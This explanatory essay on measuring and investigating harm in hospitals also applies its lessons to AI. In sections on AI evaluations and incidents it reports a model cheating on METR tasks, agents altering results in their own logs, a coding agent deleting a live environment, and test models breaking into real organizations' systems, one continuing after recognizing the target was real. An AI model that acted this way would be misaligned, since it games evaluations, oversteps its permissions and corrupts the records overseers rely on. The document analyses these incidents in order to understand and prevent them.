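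The same thing can happen when every record is accurate. If one emergency patient in ten dies nationally, a hospital with 1,000 emergency patients and 100 deaths scores 100. A neighboring hospital admits 1,000 equally sick patients, of whom 100 also die, and another 200 people with minor problems whom the first hospital would have treated and sent home. All 200 survive, but the model assigns them the average risk for emergency patients, which brings the neighbor's expected deaths to 120. The neighbor scores 83 because of its admission policy.

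Mohammed and colleagues looked for these effects in four hospitals with ratios from 88 to 143, including Mid Staffordshire. If a risk factor means the same thing everywhere, the model should predict its effect equally well at each hospital. It did so, or nearly so, for age, sex and poverty, but not for emergency admission, which raised the odds of death by 38 to 355 percent more than the model predicted, depending on the hospital. The share of emergency patients who stayed less than a day ranged from 10.4 to 20.4 percent, and the hospital with the highest mortality ratio had the smallest share in all three years of data.

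How fully the hospitals recorded patients' other illnesses also seemed to matter. As they recorded more diagnoses per patient, the effect of these illnesses differed less between hospitals.

This is good evidence that the adjustment was unreliable, but the study covered only four hospitals. Its statistical test also could not distinguish a difference in recording from a real difference in care. The researchers describe their work as independent, though the authority that paid for it had been disputing its hospitals' scores.

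Jarman replied to Hawkes that coding changes made little difference to the relative scores of most hospitals. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites some support for this, a finding that leaving patients' other illnesses out of the model changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16 percent of trusts. This is reassuring about the country as a whole, but the scores of those trusts still depend on how thoroughly their coders record other illnesses.

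### Four methods, four sets of results

Massachusetts officials considered whether to publish hospital-wide mortality ratios. They gave four vendors identical data on 2,528,624 discharges, and each vendor applied its own method. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (2010) compares the results.

The vendors counted different sets of patients. One method included 28 percent of the discharges and another 95 percent. Two of the methods produced death rates of 4.0 and 5.9 percent, while the state average was 2.1 percent. The methods also disagreed about individual patients. Their predicted risks of death had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.70.

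In 2006, 28 hospitals had a higher death rate than expected under at least one method, and 12 of these had a lower rate than expected under another. A patient choosing a hospital could therefore have received opposite advice from two vendors with the same data. The review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* repeats one writer's sardonic suggestion that hospitals might calculate their mortality in several ways and publish only the best result.

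### Do the ratios track avoidable deaths?

After the Mid Staffordshire affair, the English health service asked for a direct test of mortality ratios. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues selected 34 trusts with a wide range of ratios and had experienced doctors review 100 deaths at each. The doctors judged that 123 of the 3,400 deaths, or 3.6 percent, were more likely than not avoidable.

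The share of deaths that were avoidable was hardly any higher at trusts with high mortality ratios. A 10-point increase in the ratio was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in that share (95 percent confidence interval, −0.2 to 0.7). A second official ratio, which ignores palliative care codes, gave nearly the same result.

If 1,000 patients die at each of two hospitals, one with a ratio of 105 and the other with a ratio of 115, the first has about 48 more deaths than expected and the second about 130 more. The doctors' reviews suggest that the second hospital has about 3 more avoidable deaths than the first, and probably no more than 7 more. Counting all the excess deaths as avoidable would put the difference at 82.

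Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.45), and the study was too small to reliably detect anything but a fairly strong relationship. But the reviewers would have had to miss more than nine in ten avoidable deaths to account for the gap. Some of them may have known a trust's ratio or reputation, which would have made the relationship look stronger than it was.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the result. If 3.6 percent of deaths are avoidable, a hospital with twice the usual number of avoidable deaths will have only 3.6 percent more deaths in total, and its ratio will rise from 100 to about 104. With 1,000 expected deaths, chance alone can move the ratio by about 6 points in either direction. Hogan and colleagues say that a modeling study, Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012), *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, reached the same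 conclusion in theory.

The share of deaths judged avoidable is also an unstable score. It fell from 5.2 percent in 2009 to 3.0 percent in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but by the second period the patients were sicker, the review form drew more attention to do-not-resuscitate orders, and the researchers had reworded the question about avoidability.

### Ranking hospitals on 13 deaths each

In 2015, the British government planned to rank English hospitals by their avoidable deaths, based on reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) showed that this sample was too small to rank them. England had about 160 acute hospitals, so reviewers would review about 13 deaths from each. If 5 percent of deaths are avoidable, they would find less than one avoidable death per hospital on average.

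Even if all the hospitals were equally safe, about 82 would have no avoidable deaths, 56 would have one, and 22 would have two or more, purely by chance. Those 22 would be at the bottom of a league table, and a mostly different group would take their place the next year.

Abel and Lyratzopoulos also tried a far more favorable assumption, in which software picked out deaths with a 50 percent chance of being avoidable. By chance alone, the worst-looking hospital would still have 5.5 times as many avoidable deaths as the best-looking one. Reviewing more deaths would reduce the effect of chance, but slowly. If reviewers judged 4 of 100 deaths avoidable, as at a typical trust in the Hogan study, the true share could be from about 1.6 to 9.8 percent.

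The plan had another flaw. It would have counted a death as avoidable only if the reviewer put the chance of preventing it above 50 percent. If 100 deaths each had a 20 percent chance of being prevented, better care would have saved about 20 people, but the plan would have counted none. If each had a 60 percent chance, it would have counted 100 instead of about 60. Abel and Lyratzopoulos recommended averaging the probabilities instead. They also pointed out that mortality ratios avoid both problems, since they include every death without anyone having to classify it.

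### The case for ratios as a warning

Jarman and Dr Foster presented a high score as a reason to investigate, and Jarman never claimed that the ratio could identify avoidable deaths. Dr Foster advised hospitals to check first for errors in their data, then for unusual events or local differences in how other services worked, and then for problems in the quality of care. It advised them to focus on a particular team or person only if the evidence pointed there.

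Mid Staffordshire is the strongest argument for this use, because it suggests that a crude outside measure can be valuable when the alternative is a hospital's own assurance. In a comment on Straight Statistics, Jarman noted that the regulator had rated both Mid Staffordshire and another trust with a high ratio as good, based largely on the trusts' own reports. Inspectors later visited and found poor care at both. He added that ratios correlated with inspectors' findings but not with what hospitals reported about themselves.

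However, two other trusts in the region scored higher than Mid Staffordshire in 2005–06, at 131 and 146. Across England, about 40 percent of hospitals fell outside limits that only 0.2 percent would fall outside by chance alone, which was too many for the ratio to show an inspector where to go first.

Imperial College also sent trusts alerts about high death rates for particular conditions or operations. By August 2010 the regulator had reviewed and closed 87 alerts, a manageable number, most of them from Imperial. It closed 42 after examining the figures itself, took up 37 with the trusts and escalated 8, all at Mid Staffordshire, which it was already watching closely.

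Hogan and colleagues opposed using ratios even as a "smoke alarm" until somebody had tested them for that purpose. In a proper test, inspectors who did not know the scores would visit hospitals with low ratios as well as high ones. Until then, a high ratio seems a fair reason to read some charts, provided that managers don't get caught up in arguing about the statistic, but a low ratio is no reason to stop looking for problems. Hogan's team saw more promise in ratios for groups such as intensive care patients, where deaths are common and hospitals have detailed clinical data. Shahian, Iezzoni and Meyer (2012) judged hospital-wide mortality problematic for public reporting and suggested using selected conditions or a combination of several measures.

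### Patient safety indicators and payment

Patient safety indicators are counts of probable complications that software computes from hospital billing codes. For blood clots after surgery, the software selects patients who had an operation and checks their secondary diagnoses for a clot. It leaves out patients who were recorded as having the clot when they arrived. The rate is the number of flagged patients divided by the number of all surgical patients.

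The quality of such an indicator depends on how many of the events it flags are real and how many of the real events it flags. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 surgical patients, 100 develop a clot in the hospital. The software flags 50 patients, but chart reviewers confirm only 35, because the other 15 already had their clots when they arrived and nobody recorded this. So 70 percent of the flagged cases are real, and the indicator catches 35 percent of all real cases. If coders start to correctly record which clots were present on arrival, the number of flagged patients will fall from 50 to 35, and the hospital will appear to have reduced clots by 30 percent without having prevented any.

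More careful hospitals can also look worse. A hospital that scans every patient's legs after surgery will find clots that other hospitals miss. Classen and colleagues found that, across all kinds of harm, the indicators miss most cases.

Medicare nonetheless adjusts hospital payments based on scores like these. Its Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program combines a measure built from patient safety indicators with rates of certain infections, and cuts payments to the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals by 1 percent. Because the cutoff is relative, some hospitals would lose money even if all of them improved.

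The payment programs also cover a narrow range of harm. Maxwell counted 13 conditions on Medicare's payment lists among the events in the Inspector General's 2018 sample, about 5 percent of the 266 events that hospitals answered questions about. A hospital that concentrated on its penalty could therefore ignore the rest. The hospitals' own systems had not captured 4 of the 13.

A penalty also gives hospitals a reason to record fewer infections. A hospital can lower its infection rate by preventing infections, but also by testing fewer patients or by deciding that more infections began before admission. Maxwell cites earlier concerns that hospitals were departing from the federal definitions of infections. In 2017, the Inspector General urged Medicare to use more tools to identify gaming. Neither report proves that the penalty caused the reporting errors, and some hospitals were confused about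 the rules.

### Three scores for one AI model

Scores for AI models can depend just as heavily on how evaluators classify what they see. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated on some tasks. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated, according to R&D World, a trade magazine.

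| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model behavior. Each rule is defensible. Counting cheating as failure credits the model only with work it did properly, but the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures how well the model can get past the test, which is a different skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, even though this rule seems neutral. One of the four Massachusetts methods similarly left out 72 percent of the discharges.

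METR published all three numbers but considered none of them a robust measurement. A developer that published only one could choose the lowest to make the model seem less dangerous or the highest to make it seem more capable. The lowest estimate is especially poor reassurance, because it is low partly due to the cheating.

The time horizon measures capability, but safety measures can shift in the same way. The triage scores described earlier depended on whether a chatbot had to pick a letter, and the crash rates for driverless cars depended on which crashes the researchers counted. The agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some results in their own logs, so a score calculated from such logs could be wrong even if the definition of harm never changed.

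Companies may also want to adjust for risk, since an agent that manages payments can do more damage than one that summarizes documents. Suppose that in one month a company's agents complete 90,000 ordinary tasks, with 1 harmful event expected per 1,000, and 10,000 high-risk tasks, with 11 expected per 1,000. The expected total is 200 events, and if 200 occur, the company scores 100. If the company relabels 10,000 of the ordinary tasks as high-risk, the expected total rises to 300 and the score falls to 67, even though customers suffer the same harm.

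The test that Mohammed and colleagues used could help expose this. If high-risk tasks cause harm at a rate of 11 per 1,000 in most companies but only 6 per 1,000 in one, that company may be applying the label too freely, or its agents may be safer. Somebody would have to read a sample of the tasks to find out.

### Making a score harder to game

Anyone who publishes a score should set the definitions before seeing the results. Some later changes are unavoidable, as when England revised its palliative care rules. The publisher can then calculate at least one year's scores under both the old and new rules, so that readers can see how much of the change in scores came from the rules. An AI developer that changes its definition of a harmful action could likewise rescore its previous model under the new definition.

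Fixed definitions do not help if people apply them differently, so independent reviewers should recode a random sample of records. If they rejected half of the 40 new palliative care codes at the first hypothetical hospital, its expected deaths would fall from 120 to 110 and its ratio would rise from 83 to 91. The sample should include survivors, because the score is distorted most when patients who died are coded more thoroughly. For AI agents, reviewers should assign risk labels without knowing whether the task ended in harm.

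Someone other than the hospital or developer should calculate the score, but outsiders also have interests and make choices. Dr Foster sold monitoring software to hospitals it rated, and the four Massachusetts vendors disagreed although none of them ran a hospital. An outside evaluator should therefore publish its method in enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. Evaluators of AI models have to keep some test tasks secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model on them, but they could let a second evaluator check those tasks in private.

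No single score should decide a hospital's payment or a model's release. Several measures together are harder to manipulate than one, especially if improving one dishonestly makes another worse. A developer could reduce its rate of harm per task by having its agent refuse difficult work, but the share of tasks completed would then fall. Combining the measures into one index would hide that trade-off, create a new target for manipulation, and lead to disputes over how to weight each measure.

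## Blaming the person or examining the system

After an accident, a hospital can try to change the person who made the last mistake, or the conditions in which that person worked. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) called these the person approach and the system approach. Managers who take the person approach attribute accidents to forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and respond with warning posters, extra procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of lawsuits. In the system approach, investigators expect errors even in the best organizations, so they ask why the defenses failed to stop the one that caused the accident.

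### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, trained staff and written procedures each have holes, which open, close and move. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in several slices line up. If three defenses each independently miss one error in ten, one error in a thousand gets through all three. But a short-staffed night can weaken all three at once, and if each then misses half the errors, one in eight gets through.

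Reason traced the holes to two causes. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, such as picking up the wrong syringe. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build into the system, sometimes through decisions that seemed sensible at the time. Examples are understaffing, unreliable alarms and unworkable procedures. Latent conditions can go unnoticed for years, but managers can find and fix them before anyone gets hurt, which they can't do with active failures whose exact form they can't foresee. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

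Leape drew on the same research to explain why punishment prevents so few errors. Many errors are slips, in which a person acting out of habit does something unintended, like a driver who sets off on a trip and ends up at the office. The threat of punishment does little to prevent slips because people don't decide to make them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a gauge gave a low reading both when the pressure was low and when the gauge was broken. Dismissing the operators would have left their replacements with the same gauge.

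Leape preferred what engineers call forcing functions, which make it impossible to act until some condition is met. For example, prescribing software can reject a lethal dose. He also recommended making actions easy to reverse, or hard to perform if they are irreversible.

Reason acknowledged that blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and that it suits managers because it separates the accident from their own decisions. But he thought the person approach missed that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances tend to produce similar errors in different people.

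### The Vaught case as one nurse's fault

On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient with a bleed in the brain, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered a sedative, Versed. A nurse named RaDonda Vaught went to get it from a computerized drug cabinet. She typed "VE", did not find Versed, and used an override that unlocked many more drugs. She typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Vaught injected it and left. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died the next day.

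Vaught had several chances to notice the mistake. The screen displayed a warning that overrides were for urgent orders. Unlike Versed, vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid. Vaught read the mixing directions on the back of the vial without checking the name. She also did not stay to watch the patient.

In a statement published in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*, Vanderbilt blamed a staff member who "had bypassed multiple safety mechanisms". A commentator in Relias Media's *Nurse's Criminal Conviction Could Chill Safety Investigations* thought the case unusual because Vaught seemed to have gone around or defied so many safeguards.

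The hospital fired her within about a week. The state health department closed her case without action, then reopened it, and she lost her nursing license. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide, citing the override. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of that charge but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, according to Patient Safety Solutions. She did not go to prison.

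### The same case as a failure of defenses

In the system approach, investigators start from the same facts but examine each defense between the doctor's order and the patient. Federal inspectors and trial witnesses described most of the conditions in this table.

| Defense | What happened | Condition that weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist approves the drug | The pharmacist approved Versed, but the override released a drug nobody had approved | Nurses used overrides to get around delays at the cabinets |
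| The nurse searches the cabinet | "VE" brought up vecuronium | The cabinet searched by generic name, under which Versed is midazolam, and accepted two letters |
| The nurse reads the label | Vaught read only the directions | She had been talking to a trainee during the search |
| A scanner checks the drug's bar code | Nobody scanned it | The hospital had not yet installed scanning in radiology |
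| Staff watch the patient | Staff called for emergency help 30 minutes after Vaught took the drug from the cabinet | Hospital policy did not say how to monitor such patients, and the camera was too blurry to show breathing |

The evidence about overrides matters most, because the prosecution's case depended on them. Vaught testified that nurses used overrides every day and could not get a bag of fluids without one. Another former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, confirmed that cabinet delays affected all the nurses and that overrides were a way around the delays. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

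Radiology's own nurses had declined to give the sedative because they thought Murphey would need monitoring. When a technician asked her regular nurse about this, he said she would not need it. The injection then came from Vaught, a substitute on her first visit to that department, and not from the nurses who had recognized the danger.

Suppose each of a hospital's 1,000 nurses makes 2,000 overrides a year, and one override in 100,000 ends with a patient receiving the wrong drug. An average nurse would make this mistake once in 50 years, so it would look like a personal failing. But the hospital would have 20 cases a year, and firing the nurse responsible for one of them would leave almost all the risk in place.

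After an internal review, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the list of drugs that nurses could get by override. But almost a year after Murphey's death, a nurse could still get a similar drug in a similar way. In November 2018, federal inspectors watched a hospital pharmacist type "RO" into a cabinet and open a drawer containing rocuronium, another paralyzing drug. The bin did carry a warning label, and a total ban on overrides could also kill patients, because staff may need the drug within seconds in an emergency.

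Larger changes followed outside pressure. Medicare, which provided about 22 percent of the hospital's funding, threatened to suspend payments. The hospital then agreed to shrink-wrap paralyzing drugs and add electronic warnings, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler (2022), the university's student newspaper. Requiring a third letter in the cabinet's drug search would have separated "VER" from "VEC". EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that the cabinet maker Omnicell introduced an opt-in five-letter search in 2020 and that its competitor BD made five letters standard in 2022.

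The hospital had not reported the error to state or federal regulators, though the law required it to, and a settlement barred Murphey's family from discussing her death. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip. A state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility". The department did not discipline the hospital, because its lawyer had said it could do so only for gross negligence.

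Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. Vaught made serious mistakes that most nurses who used the override apparently did not make, and conditions at the hospital made those mistakes easier to make and harder to catch. Although the system account does not settle whether Vaught deserved punishment, it is more useful for preventing further deaths, because every repair that would protect other patients comes from it.

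### When should individuals answer?

Some leaders of the patient safety movement came to think the movement had excused too much. In a 2009 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that hospitals needed to balance "no blame" with accountability. One of their main examples was hand washing. In their view, once a hospital has trained its doctors and put sanitizer within reach, a doctor who habitually ignores the hand-washing rule is at fault, rather than the system. They proposed penalties such as short suspensions, provided that good evidence supported the rule and the hospital audited everyone fairly.

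This objection is stronger against the slogan "no blame" than against Reason's position. He wanted a "just culture", in which staff share an understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy actions. He argued that without this understanding, staff will not trust management enough to report their mistakes. Leape also wrote that hospitals need ways to identify and correct egregious behavior. Fortune (2022) made the same distinction in its account of the Vaught case, noting that a just culture does not excuse mistakes.

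David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed the best-known test for drawing the line. It sorts behavior into three kinds.

| Behavior | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A nurse means to pick up one vial and picks up its neighbor | Support the nurse and separate the vials |
| Risky habit | A nurse skips a check because everyone does and nothing has gone wrong | Coach the nurse and remove the reason for the shortcut |
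| Recklessness | A nurse knows the drug may be the wrong one and gives it anyway | Discipline |

Reason cited an estimate from Marx that about 90 percent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. If medicine is similar, only about one lapse in ten warrants discipline.

By this test, choosing vecuronium was a slip, and the override was a risky habit if nurses used it as often as Vaught said. She believed she was giving Versed, which counts against recklessness. UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a hospital newsletter, concluded that "RaDonda was NOT reckless — she was human." The American Nurses Association and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices did not support the charges. Her failure to read the label is harder to classify, because coworkers' habits and slow software do not explain it.

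The test is also vulnerable to outcome bias, since a shortcut looks more reckless once someone has died. A hospital can guard against this by checking how it treated the same behavior before the accident. If managers tolerated hundreds of overrides for routine orders and then punish a nurse for the fatal one, they are punishing the nurse partly for bad luck. Wachter and Pronovost's conditions help because they would require the hospital to enforce its rule before anyone is injured.

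### Investigations that end in retraining

Hospitals apply the system approach mainly through root cause analysis, a structured inquiry that works backward from an accident to the conditions that led to it. Many of these inquiries end in weak remedies. In 2017, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 root cause analyses from one American academic hospital and found that training was the most common type of solution proposed. Training and reminders are weak remedies because they leave the hazard in place and depend on people remembering what they learned.

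After its review, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the override list, which changed what a nurse could do. It also taught staff about safe transport and added sedation to an annual skills review, but neither step did that. Federal inspectors concluded that the hospital had failed to analyze all the causes thoroughly or prevent a recurrence.

These results are largely evidence of poor practice, not of a mistaken theory, because retraining is a remedy from the person approach. But hospitals have had decades to improve their practice. Changing a cabinet's software takes money and a manufacturer's cooperation, whereas a manager can order a training session the same afternoon. Investigators without the authority to change equipment or budgets will tend to recommend training whatever they find.

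The theory investigators use also influences what they find. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* compares Reason's Swiss cheese model with the older domino model, which represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. Four of the five mainly concern the person. An investigator who uses the domino model will probably find a careless worker, while one who uses the Swiss cheese model will probably find holes in the defenses, since every organization has some. Finding a hole is therefore weak evidence that it mattered. Investigators also need to show that closing it would have prevented the accident or would prevent others like it.

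### Who stands where the nurse stood?

When an agent deletes a folder of customer records, the model is in the nurse's position because it acted last. But a model has no license to lose, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. Several other parties helped cause the accident, and they can be held to account.

| Party | Part in the accident | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Issued the command to delete | Nothing by itself |
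| Developer | Trained the model and wrote the software around it | The model's training, and whether deletion needs confirmation |
| Deploying company | Gave the agent access to the folder | Permissions, backups and review by a second person |
| User | Gave the instruction and perhaps approved the command | The instruction, and how carefully he or she reads before approving |

The user is the easiest person to blame because theirs is usually the only name in the log. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A user who approves 200 harmless requests a day and misses the dangerous one is like a nurse who has learned to click through override warnings.

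### Kiro and the Amazon outage

A dispute at Amazon shows why it matters which party an investigator examines. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, used Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarized their account.

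Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It described a brief interruption to one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The company said that Kiro normally requests authorization before it acts, but that the employee had broader permissions than expected. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

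The critics blamed more than the agent. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Managers had set a goal for 80 percent of developers to use the tool every week and were tracking adoption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the company's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes. The employees also described a second outage that involved AI tools. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS.

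Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, but the agent's decision may still have mattered. A person with the same permissions might have made a small repair instead of deleting the environment. Amazon could test this by giving the same task to engineers and to repeated runs of Kiro in a copy of the system. The label "user error" also doesn't fit Amazon's own explanation very well, because a misconfigured role is a latent condition. Amazon's main published remedy was mandatory review by a colleague before changes to live systems, and it would have had little reason to apply this to everyone if the user had been the whole problem.

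A similar disagreement arose in March 2026. According to press reports summarized by Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Amazon may have deleted the reference because it was wrong, but anyone who later counts AI-related outages from the final version will miss incidents that an earlier author had attributed partly to AI.

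### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar behavior. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three real organizations' systems. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

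Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and test setup around the model, and an alignment failure would mean the model's aims or values were at fault. Anthropic listed several latent conditions. Nobody had checked every route to the internet or monitored the tests as they ran, and the instructions did not limit where the models could look. The usual safeguards against misuse were also off, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

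The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems and why they at first took those systems for part of the exercise, but not why they responded differently to evidence that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real, but it did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then reasoned that it was not. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack.

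Anthropic pointed out that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, so the differences may come from the scenarios and not the models. Investigators could test this by giving all three models the same scenarios, with the same false instruction, in a sealed copy of the internet. If Opus 4.7 continued far more often than the others, its training would be part of the cause, along with the misconfiguration. Anthropic partly accepted that training can be part of the cause. It said that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behavior and that it would work on this in training.

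The company's description also affects public records. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Software wrote the summary, which does not represent the OECD's official view. A researcher who used such entries to sort incidents by cause would mostly be counting companies' explanations.

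### Repairing every copy of a model

Retraining hospital staff is a weak remedy because it reaches one person at a time and people's attention still lapses. When a developer retrains a model, every copy of the new version has the change. Correcting the model therefore repairs the system, although it resembles a remedy from the person approach.

Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a day and wrongly deletes something in one of every 10,000, causing 100 accidents a day. Shutting down the session that caused one accident would achieve as little as firing one nurse. Retraining that halves the error rate would prevent 50 accidents a day. A rule that makes the agent ask before deleting might prevent 90. If both measures were used and worked independently, five accidents a day would remain.

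Retraining has disadvantages that the confirmation rule does not. It can introduce new faults, and OpenAI suspects that this happened with the agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email. Customers may also keep using the old version. A limit on permissions protects them whichever version they run, even if the next one is worse.

Having a second copy of the model review the first one's commands would be a weak defense, because the copies share flaws and the second may miss the first one's mistakes. A person, a different model or a simple program that blocks deletion would give better protection.

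### Who pays for a system failure?

A developer could use the language of the system approach to avoid responsibility. If the training, the test setup, a contractor and the user's permissions all contributed, each company can blame the others, and the customer who lost the data may get nothing. The Vaught case shows that an organization can escape responsibility without anyone acting in bad faith. The health department thought the hospital bore heavy responsibility, but the legal threshold for discipline left only the nurse to punish.

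Courts generally treat an AI system as a tool or product, so the dispute is about which person or company must pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

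California has gone further with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that somebody else was at fault, so the law would not have settled a dispute like the one over Kiro.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for the loss of data used for professional purposes. A shop whose AI agent deleted its customer records would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law.

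In a 2024 essay, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that the law should treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Courts would hold the people and companies that design and use these systems to an objective standard of care, instead of asking what the model meant to do. This approach suits accidents in which a model acted on a false belief, as in Anthropic's tests, but courts would still have to decide how much care was reasonable.

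A developer or deploying company could pay for certain losses automatically, as an insurer does, before anyone agrees on the cause, and investigate separately. Its engineers could then describe their mistakes more freely, because the customer's payment would not depend on what they admitted. The company would also have a financial reason to make repairs that work rather than just hold a training session. But automatic payment could make customers less careful about permissions and backups, so the company might reasonably require basic precautions or cover only part of the loss.

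Leape described an early example of shifting risk to the people who make the decisions. The US Air Mail Service, founded in 1918, tried to keep to its schedule in all weather, and 31 of its first 40 pilots died in the attempt. The pilots formed a union and insisted that any field controller who ordered them to fly against their judgment first fly around the field himself. In 1922 the service had no fatalities.

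## Whether measurement made care safer

Patient safety researchers counted injuries in the hope of preventing them. A few kinds of care have become much safer since then, but it is harder to show that measurement was the reason.

### Anesthesia

Patient safety advocates' favorite example of success was anesthesia. The Institute of Medicine reported that anesthesia deaths had fallen from two per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000, a 40- to 60-fold improvement. It credited better monitoring, practice guidelines and other systematic ways of reducing errors.

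The real improvement was probably smaller. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) checked the claim against research published from 1966 to 2000. Only one study had found a rate as low as one in 200,000, and it counted only deaths that occurred during the operation, in fairly healthy patients, and were caused by anesthesia alone. Lagasse suspected that the Institute had compared this narrow rate with an older, broader one.

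Lagasse also reported on 184,472 anesthetics given at two university hospital networks between 1992 and 1999, where committees of anesthesiologists had reviewed the deaths. The death rate depended heavily on which deaths were included.

| Deaths that counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An error by anesthesia staff contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,000 |
| The error was a major contribution | 4 | 1 in 46,000 |
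| The error was a major contribution and the patient was fairly healthy | 1 | 1 in 127,000 such patients |

Switching from the first definition to the last would look like a tenfold improvement without saving a single patient.

The evidence for a smaller decline is better. ECRI's *Studies Show Dramatic Improvement in Surgery- and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* (2012) summarizes a review of 87 studies, which found that anesthesia deaths fell from 357 per million patients in the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s, although patients had become sicker. But deaths from all causes around the time of surgery fell almost as steeply, from 10,603 to 1,176 per million, so much of the improvement may have come from changes that made surgery as a whole safer, or from differences between the older and newer studies.

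Some deaths may also have shifted to after the period researchers counted. In *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery*, a 2024 meta-analysis, deaths during or soon after emergency operations fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 since then. Deaths within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292, a difference that chance could explain. The two sets of figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

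Measurement helped anesthesiologists mainly by showing them how patients came to harm. According to *Improving patient safety in anesthesia* (2008), they identified the risks by studying errors and the files of closed malpractice claims, then reduced them with new equipment, simulation and reporting systems. Even a single file can reveal a hazard, such as a breathing tube placed in the esophagus instead of the windpipe, which can kill the patient within minutes. A monitor that measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath detects this mistake almost at once. The researchers were often anesthesiologists themselves, as *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* points out, so they could change their own practice.

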